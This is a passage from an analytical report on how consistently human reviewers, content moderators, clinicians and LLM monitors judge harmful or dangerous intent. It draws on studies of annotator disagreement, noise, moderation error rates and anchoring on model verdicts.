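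Lee and colleagues found a similar problem when they had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge the simulated counsellors that GPT-4o-mini had already judged. The two models agreed on whether a turn was harmful in only 41% to 62% of cases, depending on which model had played the counsellor. Even at 62% agreement, one of the two judges must have been wrong about the other 38% of turns. Lee and colleagues were testing whether judges favour models from their own family, and they found no such pattern. Even so, a benchmark could give quite different failure rates with another judge. These are small or older models, and newer ones may agree more often, but closer agreement would not by itself make them more accurate.

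A majority vote among models does not reliably solve the problem. Piot and colleagues asked three small open models for one-word verdicts on hate speech without giving them a definition. The models' majority vote had a kappa of only 0.02 to 0.07 with the human majority across the three datasets. One of the models, Mistral Nemo, scored 0.30 to 0.34 on its own. The other two scored close to chance and could outvote it whenever they made the same mistake.

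## Why monitors and reviewers disagree

An agreement figure does not show why two raters disagreed, and different causes need different remedies. If reviewers disagree because a rule has a gap, someone should rewrite the rule. If the conversation doesn't contain enough information to settle the question, neither a better rule nor better reviewers will help.

### Published taxonomies

Most taxonomies of annotator disagreement come from research on language processing. Many build on Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty's 2015 scheme, in which disagreement can come from the text, the guidelines or the annotator. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) split these sources into finer categories for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Sandri and colleagues adapted the idea to offensive language. According to the summary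 in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), they distinguished sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the dominant cause.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) probably gives the most useful account of annotator disagreement for a safety team, because it connects each cause to a remedy. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. In their terms, "error" means that an annotator did not follow the instructions, "ambiguity" that the instructions don't determine the answer, and "impossibility" that the data don't determine it. "Subjectivity" means that the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs, and "identity" that the wrong kind of annotator did the work, such as an AI model in a study of human preferences. Retraining can fix errors,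 but ambiguity calls for better instructions and impossibility for different data. Managers often treat all low agreement as error. In research the paper cites, some managers rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them, which doesn't fix the problem if the task itself is unclear.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined cases in which annotators disagreed about which of two chatbot replies was better. In one example, the replies differed in whether they helped design a video game about overthrowing the US government. Most disagreements came from taste or from vague requests. Errors in the replies, such as invented facts, played a part in 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other, while differences in length played a part in 38% and 44%. Classifying these causes also took judgment, and three of the researchers who did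 so independently reached kappas of only 0.59 and 0.58.

In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), annotators revisited their disagreements about what 47 Reddit comments implied, this time seeing one another's answers. Originally, they had all given the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted some different answers as equally correct, the figure was at least 72% on every question. For example, one comment about an earthquake in Turkey implied both that Muslim Turks had suffered harm and that President Erdoğan had behaved badly, and annotators had picked different implications. Most of the remaining disagreements came from readings that the annotators considered defensible. The result probably overstates their agreement, because colleagues may be generous when they review each other's answers and the annotators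 had already agreed that these comments were toxic.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, approach the problem from the other end. They start from the pattern of disagreement in the data and only then look for causes. Noise, in their sense, is unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. Sibony and Sunstein, in their own summary of the book, illustrate it with two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. Level noise arises because one judge is harsher on average. Pattern noise arises because the judges would rank the defendants differently, and it is often the largest part. Occasion noise arises because the same judge decides differently when tired or in a hurry. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to cancer treatment, counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise and gives the formula:

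system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Suppose that Ines and Tom, the two raters who disagreed about the warehouse novelist, score four conversations from 0 to 100 for dangerous intent:

| Conversation | Ines | Tom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rant about a former manager | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Warehouse novel | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Questions about a neighbour's routine | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Stated plan to hurt a relative | 80 | 70 | 75 |
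| Average | 50 | 40 | 45 |

On the novel, each score is 15 points from the average of the two, and on the other three conversations it is 5 points. System noise² is the mean of the squared distances (225, 25, 25 and 25), which is 75. Each rater's own average is 5 points from the overall average of 45, so level noise² is 25. The other 50 is pattern noise². Calibrating Tom's scores by adding 10 points to each would remove only the level noise, a third of the squared noise. He and Ines would then agree exactly on the rant and the stated plan, but they would still be 20 points apart on the novel and on the neighbour.

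Some of the remaining 50 may come from Tom's mood that day, and some from a fixed belief that people who write novels are harmless. To separate the two, both raters would have to score the same conversations again some weeks later. A fixed belief would also affect Tom's scores for other novelists. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) points out that apparent noise at one level of analysis may be a systematic difference at another.

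### Gaps in the definition

In the Cisco experiment, four annotators reviewed a request for a persuasive article claiming that the Armenian Genocide's death toll was grossly inflated, and one flagged it as hate speech. The written definition covered the glorification of hate but didn't mention genocide denial, and Berlin and Swanda accept that this was a gap.

Gaps like this tend to produce clusters of disagreement on one type of request, often between raters who otherwise agree. Models can help find these gaps. Three frontier models used the definitions to label real ChatGPT conversations and still disagreed 191 times about intent or content. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample by hand and found that most cases were ambiguous, and that each model had cited a different provision of the same document. The largest group, more than 30 cases, involved role play directed at real people.

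The remedy is an explicit ruling, preferably with an example, that settles every later case of the same type. A ruling works well for questions of policy. It can't settle what a particular user wants, but it can set a default label for raters to use when they don't know.

### Missing context

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) notes that whether a message containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it. Judgments of intent often depend on facts outside the text too. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what time a certain office building empties in the evening. A week earlier, on another account, the same person wrote at length about a grudge against someone who works there. A reviewer who can see both accounts has reason to worry, but a monitor that reads only the later conversation could reasonably label it harmless.

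If raters disagree because they lack context, they will give middling scores or report low confidence. Seeing more material will bring them closer together, but discussing the case won't. A company can test this by giving half its raters the conversation alone and the other half the user's wider history as well. The students in the AIMS experiment saw only a single prompt, so missing context may explain some of their disagreement.

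The remedy is to show raters more or let them answer "cannot tell". But labelling longer passages can hide repetition. Harvey and colleagues interviewed someone who had labelled trial transcripts for sexual stereotypes about women. Her team chose longer units of text because this improved agreement, but then a stereotype that a lawyer repeated three times counted only once. The same problem arises when a user keeps returning to the same possible victim, because the repetition is part of the evidence and a single label for the conversation doesn't record it.

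### Different thresholds for the same reading

Two reviewers can understand a conversation identically and still disagree because they start with different levels of suspicion. Probability theory gives a simple rule for this:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

Two reviewers can interpret a conversation the same way and still disagree about whether the user is dangerous, because they assume different base rates. Suppose both think the conversation is 50 times as likely to come from someone planning an attack as from someone who isn't. A reviewer who assumes that 1 in 10,000 users is planning an attack should put the probability at about 0.5%, while one who assumes 1 in 100 should put it at about 34%.

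One reason monitors and reviewers disagree is that they see different conversations. A monitor screens ordinary traffic, where almost nobody is dangerous, while a reviewer reads conversations that a monitor has already flagged. This justifies some extra suspicion from the reviewer. But if the monitor flagged a conversation because of one sentence, a reviewer who treats the flag and the sentence as separate evidence is counting the same evidence twice.

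Berlin and Swanda tried to control suspicion by giving each definition a "conservatism" level, such as high or moderate. Harassment had a high level, which told raters to flag only unambiguous cases. Models still interpreted these words differently, and Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that the words don't set a common starting point.

When two raters disagree because their thresholds differ, the stricter one flags more conversations of almost every kind, including most of those the more lenient one flags. Their scores also rank the conversations similarly. The company can then collect scores instead of yes-or-no labels, adjust for each rater's average, and apply one cut-off to everyone. If it knows roughly what proportion of flagged cases has turned out to be serious, it can also share that figure with reviewers.

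### Values and background

Disagreement about hate speech can reflect annotators' different value systems, according to *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021). Models trained by different companies can differ in a similar way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared six models' judgments of replies that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the replies unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice at all, while the other models mostly considered them safe. The models disagreed about what chatbots should do, so reading the replies more carefully would not have resolved the disagreement.

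In the data, the same raters consistently take the same side on a topic, and they keep their labels when they see the cases again. Discussion clarifies their reasons but doesn't change their labels. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) recommends treating disagreement as a sign that several readings are valid at once. That is sensible for judging whether a joke is offensive, but a company deciding whether to ban someone eventually needs one answer, so it has to choose whose values apply and write that down.

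Background also affects what raters know. A reviewer who hunts will read a question about how far a rifle bullet carries as ordinary, while one who has never held a gun may find it sinister, and one of them may be better placed to judge. Such disagreements will concentrate in particular subjects, and the remedy is to send those cases to someone who knows the subject or to explain to the other raters what is normal in it.

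### Mistakes and changes over time

Some disagreements come from labeling mistakes. One of the four Cisco annotators did not label a request for instructions to make a synthetic opioid as non-violent crime, although the definition clearly covered the drug. The annotator had apparently filed the request under chemical weapons. Annotators usually withdraw such labels when they see the case again alongside the rule. When Schouten and colleagues had annotators recheck their labels this way, errors explained the disagreement on 2% to 21% of comments, depending on the question. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly blamed errors on fatigue and shortcuts such as judging by keywords. Feedback and shorter shifts help with both, and a second independent reading catches many of the mistakes that remain.

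Researchers rarely check whether raters agree with themselves. Of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research, only 56 reported having the same annotator label the same items twice. One interviewee said of the idea, "check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done". The check takes little effort, since a company only has to slip old cases back into the queue. It also helps show how much agreement to expect between reviewers. If each of two reviewers reverses one in ten of their own labels after a month, they will agree with each other on only about nine in ten even if their views are identical.

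LLM monitors, as companies usually run them, can give different outputs for the same input, so Sibony and Sunstein's description of algorithms as noise-free doesn't apply to them. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that a model given the same definition can label a borderline case differently on different runs, although they ran each model only once per case. Translation can also change a verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the same replies to queries about violence and crime in English and five other languages. Its safety verdicts agreed 85% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50. Running a monitor several times and sending cases with inconsistent labels to a person is the counterpart of a second reading.

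### The 91 cases at Cisco

Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which most of the people and most of the models gave different intent labels, and found two systematic failures by annotators. Annotators often marked a conversation under a related category, such as Financial Harm, and then did not also mark it as Non-Violent Crime, although each category needed its own answer. Annotators also flagged content that seemed harmful but did not meet the written conditions, such as a death threat with no identifiable target or political criticism of a public figure. Berlin and Swanda do not report how many of the 91 cases each failure explains.

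An annotator who files a case under a related category gives it the wrong label but may still have recognised the harm. Two of the four annotators did not label a request for an insulting note, full of racial slurs, to a Jewish classmate as harassment. Berlin and Swanda think these two probably considered it hate speech. That difference would not matter to a company that acts on any harmful category. The models also had an easier task, because they considered only one category each time they labelled a conversation. Showing annotators one category at a time would make the comparison fairer and might remove much of the problem.

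Disagreements over surface harm are harder to dismiss as human error. Two annotators flagged a request for a convincing bomb threat as harassment. They were wrong under the definition, which requires a real, identifiable target. That rule is reasonable for harassment if another category covers bomb threats, but it would be a very poor rule for dangerous intent, because a person may want to bomb a building and never name it to a chatbot. If the annotators were judging whether the person could be dangerous, their flags were reasonable.

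The history of the harassment definition also supports the annotators. All four had flagged most of the cases that the models missed under the first version, and Cisco later revised the definition. If Cisco had treated those labels as failures to follow instructions, it might have kept a definition that was too narrow.

Berlin and Swanda generally treat disagreement between models as evidence of a gap in the definition, but in these 91 cases they mainly blame the annotators. They inferred the annotators' reasons from the labels and don't report asking the annotators themselves. A better test would be to show each annotator the relevant rule. Annotators who then change the label made an error, but if they understand the rule and think it is wrong, their objection should go to whoever writes the definition. Judging from the published examples, the sibling-category cases look like errors that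 the labelling process encouraged, while the surface-harm cases are probably a mixture of errors and fair objections.

### Errors typical of language models

Ferrao and colleagues examine in the most detail how a model misreads intent. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the students' labels and descriptions of intent and studied its mistakes on three test sets. On the two with many adversarial prompts, 64% and 69% of the mistakes were harmful prompts that the model labelled safe. On ToxicChat, which comes from real users, 52% of the mistakes were harmless prompts that it labelled harmful. A company that tests its monitor mainly on adversarial prompts may therefore be unprepared for the number of false alarms in ordinary traffic.

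Alarming words caused many of the false alarms. One user asked whether the chatbot was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities. The model correctly described this as a question about such instructions but labelled it harmful. Another version of the model, which the researchers had also rewarded for describing intent accurately, gave almost the same description and labelled the prompt safe, so the first model's mistake was in turning the intent into a label. Other small models have the same weakness, as do people who judge by keywords. When GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed in the Cisco study, Nano was the one that flagged the conversation in 93% of cases, sometimes because it treated fictional characters as real targets.

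The opposite error is to accept a fictional or professional frame without question. On many of the harmful prompts it missed, the Llama model's description of the user's intent repeated words such as "fictional" or "researcher" and left out the harmful part of the request. But most people who say they are writing a novel are telling the truth. In one prompt, a self-described civil engineer asked for the safest way to demolish a huge old structure. The annotator labelled the prompt harmful, but every version of the model labelled it safe. Ferrao and colleagues concede that the models' reading was not obviously wrong, and no one can tell from the prompt alone who was right.

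Further training reduced both kinds of error. At least one of three improved versions gave the right label on 66% to 73% of the original mistakes, depending on the test set. No single version did that well because they corrected different mistakes. Some were less often misled by framing, and others by alarming words. Larger models probably make fewer of these errors, but this analysis did not include them.

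Models can also miss intent that is spread over many messages. Suppose a user makes three remarks in three weeks, each five times as likely to come from someone planning an attack as from someone who isn't. If 1 in 10,000 users is planning an attack, any one remark raises the probability that this user is planning one to only 0.05%. If the remarks are independent evidence, all three together raise it to 1.2%. A monitor that flags anything above 1% would therefore miss this user if it scored each message separately, but not if it combined the evidence.

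Berlin and Swanda have their models label whole conversations for this reason, but they don't measure how often a model given the whole conversation still fails to connect the remarks. Ferrao and colleagues tested only single prompts. Data from live systems probably won't show how often models miss the connection, because reviewers rarely see a conversation that the monitor didn't flag.

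## How consistent human content moderators are

Social media companies have far more experience than AI companies in having people judge threats. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), about 40,000 people work on safety and security at Meta, compared with OpenAI's small team. Content moderators mostly answer the policy question, and they judge posts rather than long private conversations. But when a post threatens or incites violence, they often have to consider whether the writer means it, which is close to judging dangerous intent. Platforms publish little about how often their moderators agree, so most agreement figures come from studies in which annotators labelled posts.

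### Agreement on threats and extremism

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three annotators gave each tweet one of three labels, and a second label separated violent from non-violent hate. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024) had annotators place radical content in French on a scale that ends with explicit calls for violence. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) had two annotators look for six features of hostile posts, including "action orientation", which is probably the closest to incitement. In *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022), one annotator collected passages of extreme speech and a second sorted them into types without seeing the first annotator's labels.

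| Study | Material | Raters | Judgment | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Tweets | 3 | Hate speech, three labels | 0.50 |
| Same study | Tweets | Pairs | Violent or non-violent hate | 0.67 |
| *Beyond Dataset Creation* | 2,624 French examples | More than 2 | Level of radicalisation | 0.50 |
| Same study | Same examples | More than 2 | Call for action | 0.43 |
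| *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* | 100 posts | 2 | Action orientation | 0.50 |
| *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* | Passages of extreme speech | 2 | Type of extreme speech | 0.23 |

Most of these values are close to 0.5, about the same as for the students who judged chatbot prompts in the AIMS experiment. The two annotators who looked for action orientation gave the same label to 93% of posts. Together with the kappa, this implies that both flagged only about 4 of the 100 posts and disagreed on another 7. They agreed much better on dehumanisation, with a kappa of 0.82, perhaps because it is easier to recognise from the wording.

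The kappa of 0.23 is low partly because of how the annotators collected the passages. Each passage had already struck one person as extreme, so the second person had to make fine distinctions among similar cases. The study also gives an ICC of 0.41 for the average of two ratings. The same data imply an ICC of about 0.26 for a single rating, which is more relevant if one moderator decides each case.

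Violence is not an unusually hard category to judge. The tweet annotators had a kappa of 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams, although raw agreement was above 97% for both. Agreement on violent hate also varied by language, from 0.45 to 0.79.

### Crowd workers, trained moderators and experts

None of these studies had crowd workers, trained moderators and policy experts label the same posts, so any comparison between the groups is indirect. *HateModerate* (2023) notes that people without expertise find it hard to agree on what is hateful. Its 28 graduate students therefore reused labels from existing datasets where they could, and two experts on online hate oversaw their work.

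Training probably makes moderators more consistent, but *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) argues that raising agreement this way loses meaningful differences in how people interpret speech. A company that wants every moderator to apply the same rule may accept that loss. But if the rule is poor, training will make moderators apply it more consistently and leave fewer disagreements to reveal the problem.

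Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) checked Google moderators' decisions on 500 comments in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*. Two researchers relabelled the comments using the public policy text, and a third helped settle disagreements. The researchers agreed with the moderators on 96% of the comments removed for violent extremism, and the other 4% lacked context.

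However, the researchers agreed with only 77% of the moderators' decisions to allow a comment. They thought 8% of the allowed comments broke a rule and could not decide on 15%. One comment they could not decide on read "Shoot that dirtbag horse!", which could be a threat or a remark about a video game. Unlike the researchers, the moderators had seen the surrounding page and were trained in the policies. Some of the 8% may therefore be the researchers' mistakes, and the figure is a rough indication of what moderators miss.

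Thomas and colleagues also cite a blog post in which GPT-4 did almost as well as moderators with limited training but worse than experts. This suggests that expertise matters, but the post gave no details of the experiment.

Independent experts disagree with platforms much more often in disputed cases. EU users can ask Appeals Centre Europe to review a platform's decision, and its experts decide whether the platform followed its own policies. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the experts examined the content in about 2,900 cases between April 2025 and March 2026 and overturned the platform in 59% of them. When someone complained that a platform had left up content about violence or crime, the experts sided with the complainant in 138 of 183 cases. These figures are not error rates for moderators, because people dispute only decisions they think are wrong, and software made some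 of the decisions.

### How platforms check their moderators

In double review, two moderators judge the same post, and a third usually settles any disagreement. This catches lapses of attention well, but not mistakes both moderators make because they received the same poor guidance. It also doubles the work, so it makes sense to reserve it for hard cases. *Venire* (2024) describes a system for volunteer communities in which a model predicts where moderators would disagree and sends those cases to a panel. The moderators also wanted to read the log of panel decisions to improve their rules.

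In an audit, a more senior reviewer rechecks a sample of past decisions. Meta regularly audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and human reviewers, but its report for Facebook gives no results for the reviewers. Credible threats are also so rare that a random sample usually contains too few to estimate how often moderators miss one.

Platforms can also slip test items with known answers into the queue to check whether moderators know the rules and are paying attention. But someone has to be sure of the answers first, so test items tend to be clearer than the difficult cases. Moderators who recognise a test item may also take more care with it than with their normal work.

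Appeals are easier to collect, but they reveal errors only in decisions that users contest. *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a case from late 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Anyone who tracked only the total number of appeals would have missed a probable rise in wrongful removals.

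On social media, people can complain when a platform leaves a threat up. Facebook users contested about 1.9 million decisions to leave posts up in the first half of 2025, and Meta then removed about 190,000 of those posts. A private conversation with a chatbot usually has no other reader who could report a missed threat.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish reports on their moderation. According to the European Commission, these must include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. As Davy points out, the Act does not require the same for human decisions, so readers have to infer what they can about their accuracy from removals and appeals.

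Facebook's figures for violence and incitement are the most relevant, because people do most of the moderation in that category. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 682,851 posts in the EU for violence and incitement. Automation accounted for 11% of these removals, compared with 81% across all categories. Users appealed 120,055 times, and Facebook restored 19,443 posts, or about 16 for every 100 appeals. Across all categories, it restored about 35 per 100.

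People whose violent posts were rightly removed may be more inclined to appeal than people who posted spam. The company also judges the appeals itself, and a second moderator who follows the same wrong interpretation will uphold the first one's error. For these reasons, the appeals don't show that the people who judge violence are twice as accurate as the rest of the system. More broadly, the European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed since the DSA began to apply.

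Meta reports that it later restored 4.1% of what its automated systems had acted on across Facebook and Instagram. It considers this only a rough indicator, since some restored posts did break the rules and some wrongly removed posts are never restored. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok confirmed 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions as accurate in the second half of 2025. Because Meta's figure is a restoration rate and TikTok's is a confirmation rate, they cannot show which company makes fewer mistakes.

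Outside the DSA reports, Meta has begun to publish its precision, the share of removals that were correct, which it measures directly instead of inferring from appeals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% and 92% respectively for the first half of 2026, so nearly one removal in ten was still wrong by the company's own standard. These figures combine human and automated decisions on every kind of content. They don't show how precise human moderators are on threats or how many threats they miss.

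The EU introduced standard templates for transparency reports covering the second half of 2025, but comparisons remain difficult. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems with the data from all eight of the largest social media platforms. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026), a Danish government study, found that the same platforms had put about 240 million moderation decisions into a vague "other" category.

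### Language, training and workload

Moderators can't judge threats in a language they don't read, and the Danish study found that no platform had moderators for all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had none who spoke Danish. TikTok had cut its Danish-speaking moderators from 27 to 11 since 2023.

It is harder to show that having too few reviewers causes errors. In the first half of 2025, the share of automated decisions on Facebook posts that Meta later overturned ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, a language for which Facebook and Instagram together had one reviewer. But the rate was also 23.1% in Italian, which had 343 reviewers, and only 6.3% in Irish, which had none. A low rate may mean that few people appealed or that nobody could recognise the error.

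There is better evidence that training changes how reviewers label content. To estimate how common harmful content is, Meta has people label samples of what users view. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an apparent rise of about half in nudity and sexual content on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. The company attributes this to better reviewer training and changes in workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. A safety team that retrains its reviewers could likewise see its monitor's measured precision rise or fall even if the monitor has not changed.

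*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how a reviewer's attention changes during a long session. In its small experiment, people checked AI-generated video ads for mistakes, such as a product with an extra pocket. One reviewer who worked without AI help marked the product wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20. The median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5.

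The same reviewer had marked 59% of the scenes in the last ads two weeks earlier, with an AI model's findings on screen, so those ads were not simply better. The reviewer also sped up, so we can't tell fatigue from haste. This is one person checking ads, and the effect may not be the same size for threats. A company could look for the same pattern by comparing how often each reviewer upholds flags at the start and end of a shift.

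### Google's study of assisted raters

Thomas and colleagues tested how an LLM could help Google's moderators, whom they call raters. They used 40,000 comments that raters had found to break rules on hate speech, violent extremism, harassment or election misinformation, and 10,000 that broke none. The better of their two models, PaLM 2 text-unicorn, matched the raters' verdicts on 91.1% of comments in the test for violent extremism. That model is now several generations old, but the ways of combining it with people are still relevant:

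- Pre-filtering: the model removes clearly harmless comments from the queue.
- Rapid escalation: the model acts on clear violations without waiting for a rater, or moves them to the front of the queue.
- Autonomous rating: the model decides every case alone.
- Validation: the model also judges what a rater has judged, and disagreements go to more raters.
- Assistance: the model points out relevant passages while the rater decides.

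The researchers simulated the first four with the existing labels. In a violent extremism queue that was half violations, the model could filter out 85.8% of harmless comments while passing on 95% of the violations. To pass on 99% of the violations, it could filter out only 54.5% of harmless comments. It could escalate 82.5% of the violations if 95% of its escalations had to be correct, but only 41.5% if 99% had to be. Autonomous rating was the least suitable, because the model still disagreed with the raters too often.

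For validation, the researchers reviewed 400 comments on which the model and the raters disagreed. On violent extremism, they sided with the rater in 50% of cases and with the model in 34%, and the rest lacked context. On hate speech, they sided with the model slightly more often than with the rater (49% to 43%). A disagreement is therefore worth a second look, but it isn't good evidence that the person was wrong.

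Google then ran two pilots in a live queue of user reports, about 90% of which turned out to be unfounded. In the first, the model classified 2,700 items over 30 days without affecting what happened to them. It could have removed 41.5% of the items from the queue while keeping 95.1% of the violations. If about 10% of the items were violations, as was usual for the queue, the model would have discarded around 13 of 270. That may be acceptable for insults, but if the 13 were threats, one of them could be serious.

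Meta already uses LLMs to remove some posts from review queues when it is highly confident that the posts break no rules, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. But *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be most confident about posts that people disagree on, such as satire and coded language. A filter based on confidence can therefore keep the hardest cases away from human reviewers.

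The second pilot tested whether the model could assist raters by highlighting keywords in the text. Volunteer raters used the feature for two weeks, and the researchers compared the results with the same raters' work in the previous two weeks, with more than 500 items in each period. Precision rose by 11 percentage points and recall by 9, and the time per item did not change significantly. These are large gains, but volunteers may be unusually receptive to such a tool, and the items or the raters' experience may have changed between the two periods. A trial that randomly assigned highlighting to items would settle whether it caused the gains.

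The comments were also very short (half had 11 words or fewer), and the model became less accurate as they got longer. Chatbot conversations are far longer, so the accuracy and the gains from highlighting may not carry over to monitoring them.

### Anchoring on the model's verdict

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that assistance may bias raters toward agreeing with the model. This is anchoring, the tendency of people to keep their judgments close to a suggestion they have already seen. It matters for safety teams because human reviewers are supposed to check the monitor.

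Agarwaal and colleagues measured how much reviewers' marks depend on seeing a model's findings. With the findings on screen, a majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later saw the same 60 ads without the findings did so in 26% of scenes on average. One of them had also taken part in the first round, and that reviewer's rate fell from 57% to 19%. The difference remained when reviewers without the findings spent at least 4.1 minutes on an ad, which was the median time for reviewers who had them. In those reviews, they marked the product as wrong in 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority who saw the findings on the same ads.

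Some of the extra marks were probably correct, because a defect is easier to see once someone points it out. The reviewers rejected 153 of the model's 187 findings about mispronounced words but accepted 75% of its findings about the product. On a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the model's output, only 46% of its product flags were right. The ads in the main experiment probably had more defects than that set, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Agarwaal and colleagues had no independent labels for those ads and could not tell how many of the extra marks were right.

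Seeing the same model findings can also make reviewers agree more with one another. When more than one reviewer saw a scene, only one of them marked the problem in 26 of the 29 cases the model had not flagged, compared with 30 of the 260 it had. The flagged defects may have been more obvious, but reviewers who see the same findings are no longer independent of each other. Agreement between two reviewers is therefore weaker evidence if both saw a monitor's verdict than if neither did.

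Reviewers who defer to a monitor can make it seem more precise than it is. Suppose a monitor flags 100 conversations, of which 10 really show dangerous intent. A reviewer who judges them independently correctly upholds 9 of those 10 flags and wrongly upholds 9 of the other 90, for a total of 18. If the reviewer instead accepts the flag without question half the time, the total rises to about 59. The company would then record a precision of 59% for a monitor whose true precision is 10%.

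Google's pilot gives some reason to think assistance does not always have this effect. The researchers designed the model's instructions to favour recall, so raters who simply followed the model would probably have become less precise, but precision rose among the raters in the pilot. The feature highlighted words instead of showing a verdict, which may have encouraged raters to check the evidence for themselves.

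Hiding the monitor's score from reviewers would remove only part of the problem, because reviewers who see only flagged conversations already know the monitor's verdict. To measure the effect, a company could mix unflagged conversations into the queue and reveal the monitor's verdict for a random half of the queue. If reviewers uphold many more flags when they can see the verdict, they are partly copying the monitor.

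## How well clinicians agree on who is dangerous

Courts and hospitals ask psychiatrists and psychologists whether a particular person is likely to hurt someone. This is closer to what a safety team has to decide before it calls the police than the work of content moderators, who mostly compare posts with a company's written rules. Although the question is about likelihood, clinicians also have to consider what the person wants. Researchers have studied how well clinicians agree since at least the 1970s, and the results depend heavily on how the clinicians reach their judgment and what they know about the person.

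### Judgment without a structure

In *The Reliability of Dangerousness Assessments*, Montandon and Harding (1984) gave 16 case histories to 193 raters from six countries and several professions. The raters judged how dangerous each person was and how best to manage the case. Agreement on dangerousness reached 60% for only 4 of the 16 cases. Psychiatrists agreed with one another no better than the other raters did, although they tended to rate people as more dangerous. Montandon and Harding concluded that the results did not support dangerousness as a scientifically valid concept.

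Clinicians probably disagree partly because "dangerous" combines how likely harm is with how serious it would be. Two raters may agree that a man will get into another bar fight and will almost certainly never kill anyone, and still disagree about whether he is dangerous. A review form that asks whether a user is "dangerous" would have the same weakness as one with a single box marked "concerning".

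Quinsey and Ambtman (1979), who compared psychiatrists' and teachers' assessments of mentally ill offenders, found very low agreement between individuals but high correlations between the averages of groups. These findings are compatible, as a standard formula for the reliability of an average shows:

reliability of the average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater. If r is 0.20, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.43, and the average of 20 has a reliability of 0.83. The averages from two groups of 20 would correlate at about 0.83, even though any two people in them agree very little. The raters share an impression of each case, but their individual differences obscure it until enough ratings are averaged.

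Averaging clinicians' ratings removes individual quirks but keeps what the raters have in common, including their mistakes. Werner, Rose and colleagues (1984), in *Psychiatrists' judgments of dangerousness in patients on an acute care unit*, found that psychiatrists relied on hostility, agitation, suspiciousness and previous assaults to predict violence, but a different set of factors correlated with actual violence among the patients. A group average is also a poor guide to a review team in which one or two people decide each case.

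Emergency psychiatry is perhaps the closest clinical parallel to a review queue, since doctors there must decide quickly and with incomplete information. Yet *Interrater Agreement Among Psychiatrists in Psychiatric Emergency Assessments* (1998) noted that nobody had studied whether assessors in these services agreed on matters such as danger to self.

### Probabilities that depend on the form

Slovic and Monahan, in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, tested whether asking for a probability instead of a label makes judgments of danger more precise. They had 137 forensic clinicians each read eight short descriptions of psychiatric patients and estimate the probability that each patient would harm someone within three years. The clinicians also said whether each patient was dangerous and whether the authorities should force the patient into treatment if necessary.

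About half of the clinicians circled the probability on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The others used a scale with several small values, including 1 in 1,000 and 2%. Its top category was "greater than 40%", which Slovic and Monahan counted as 70% when they calculated averages.

| | Scale in steps of 10% | Scale with small values |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability of harm | 41% | 19% |
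| Judgments that a patient was dangerous | 33% | 33% |
| Judgments in favour of forced treatment | 35% | 35% |
| Share called dangerous when the stated probability was 20% | 2% | 53% |

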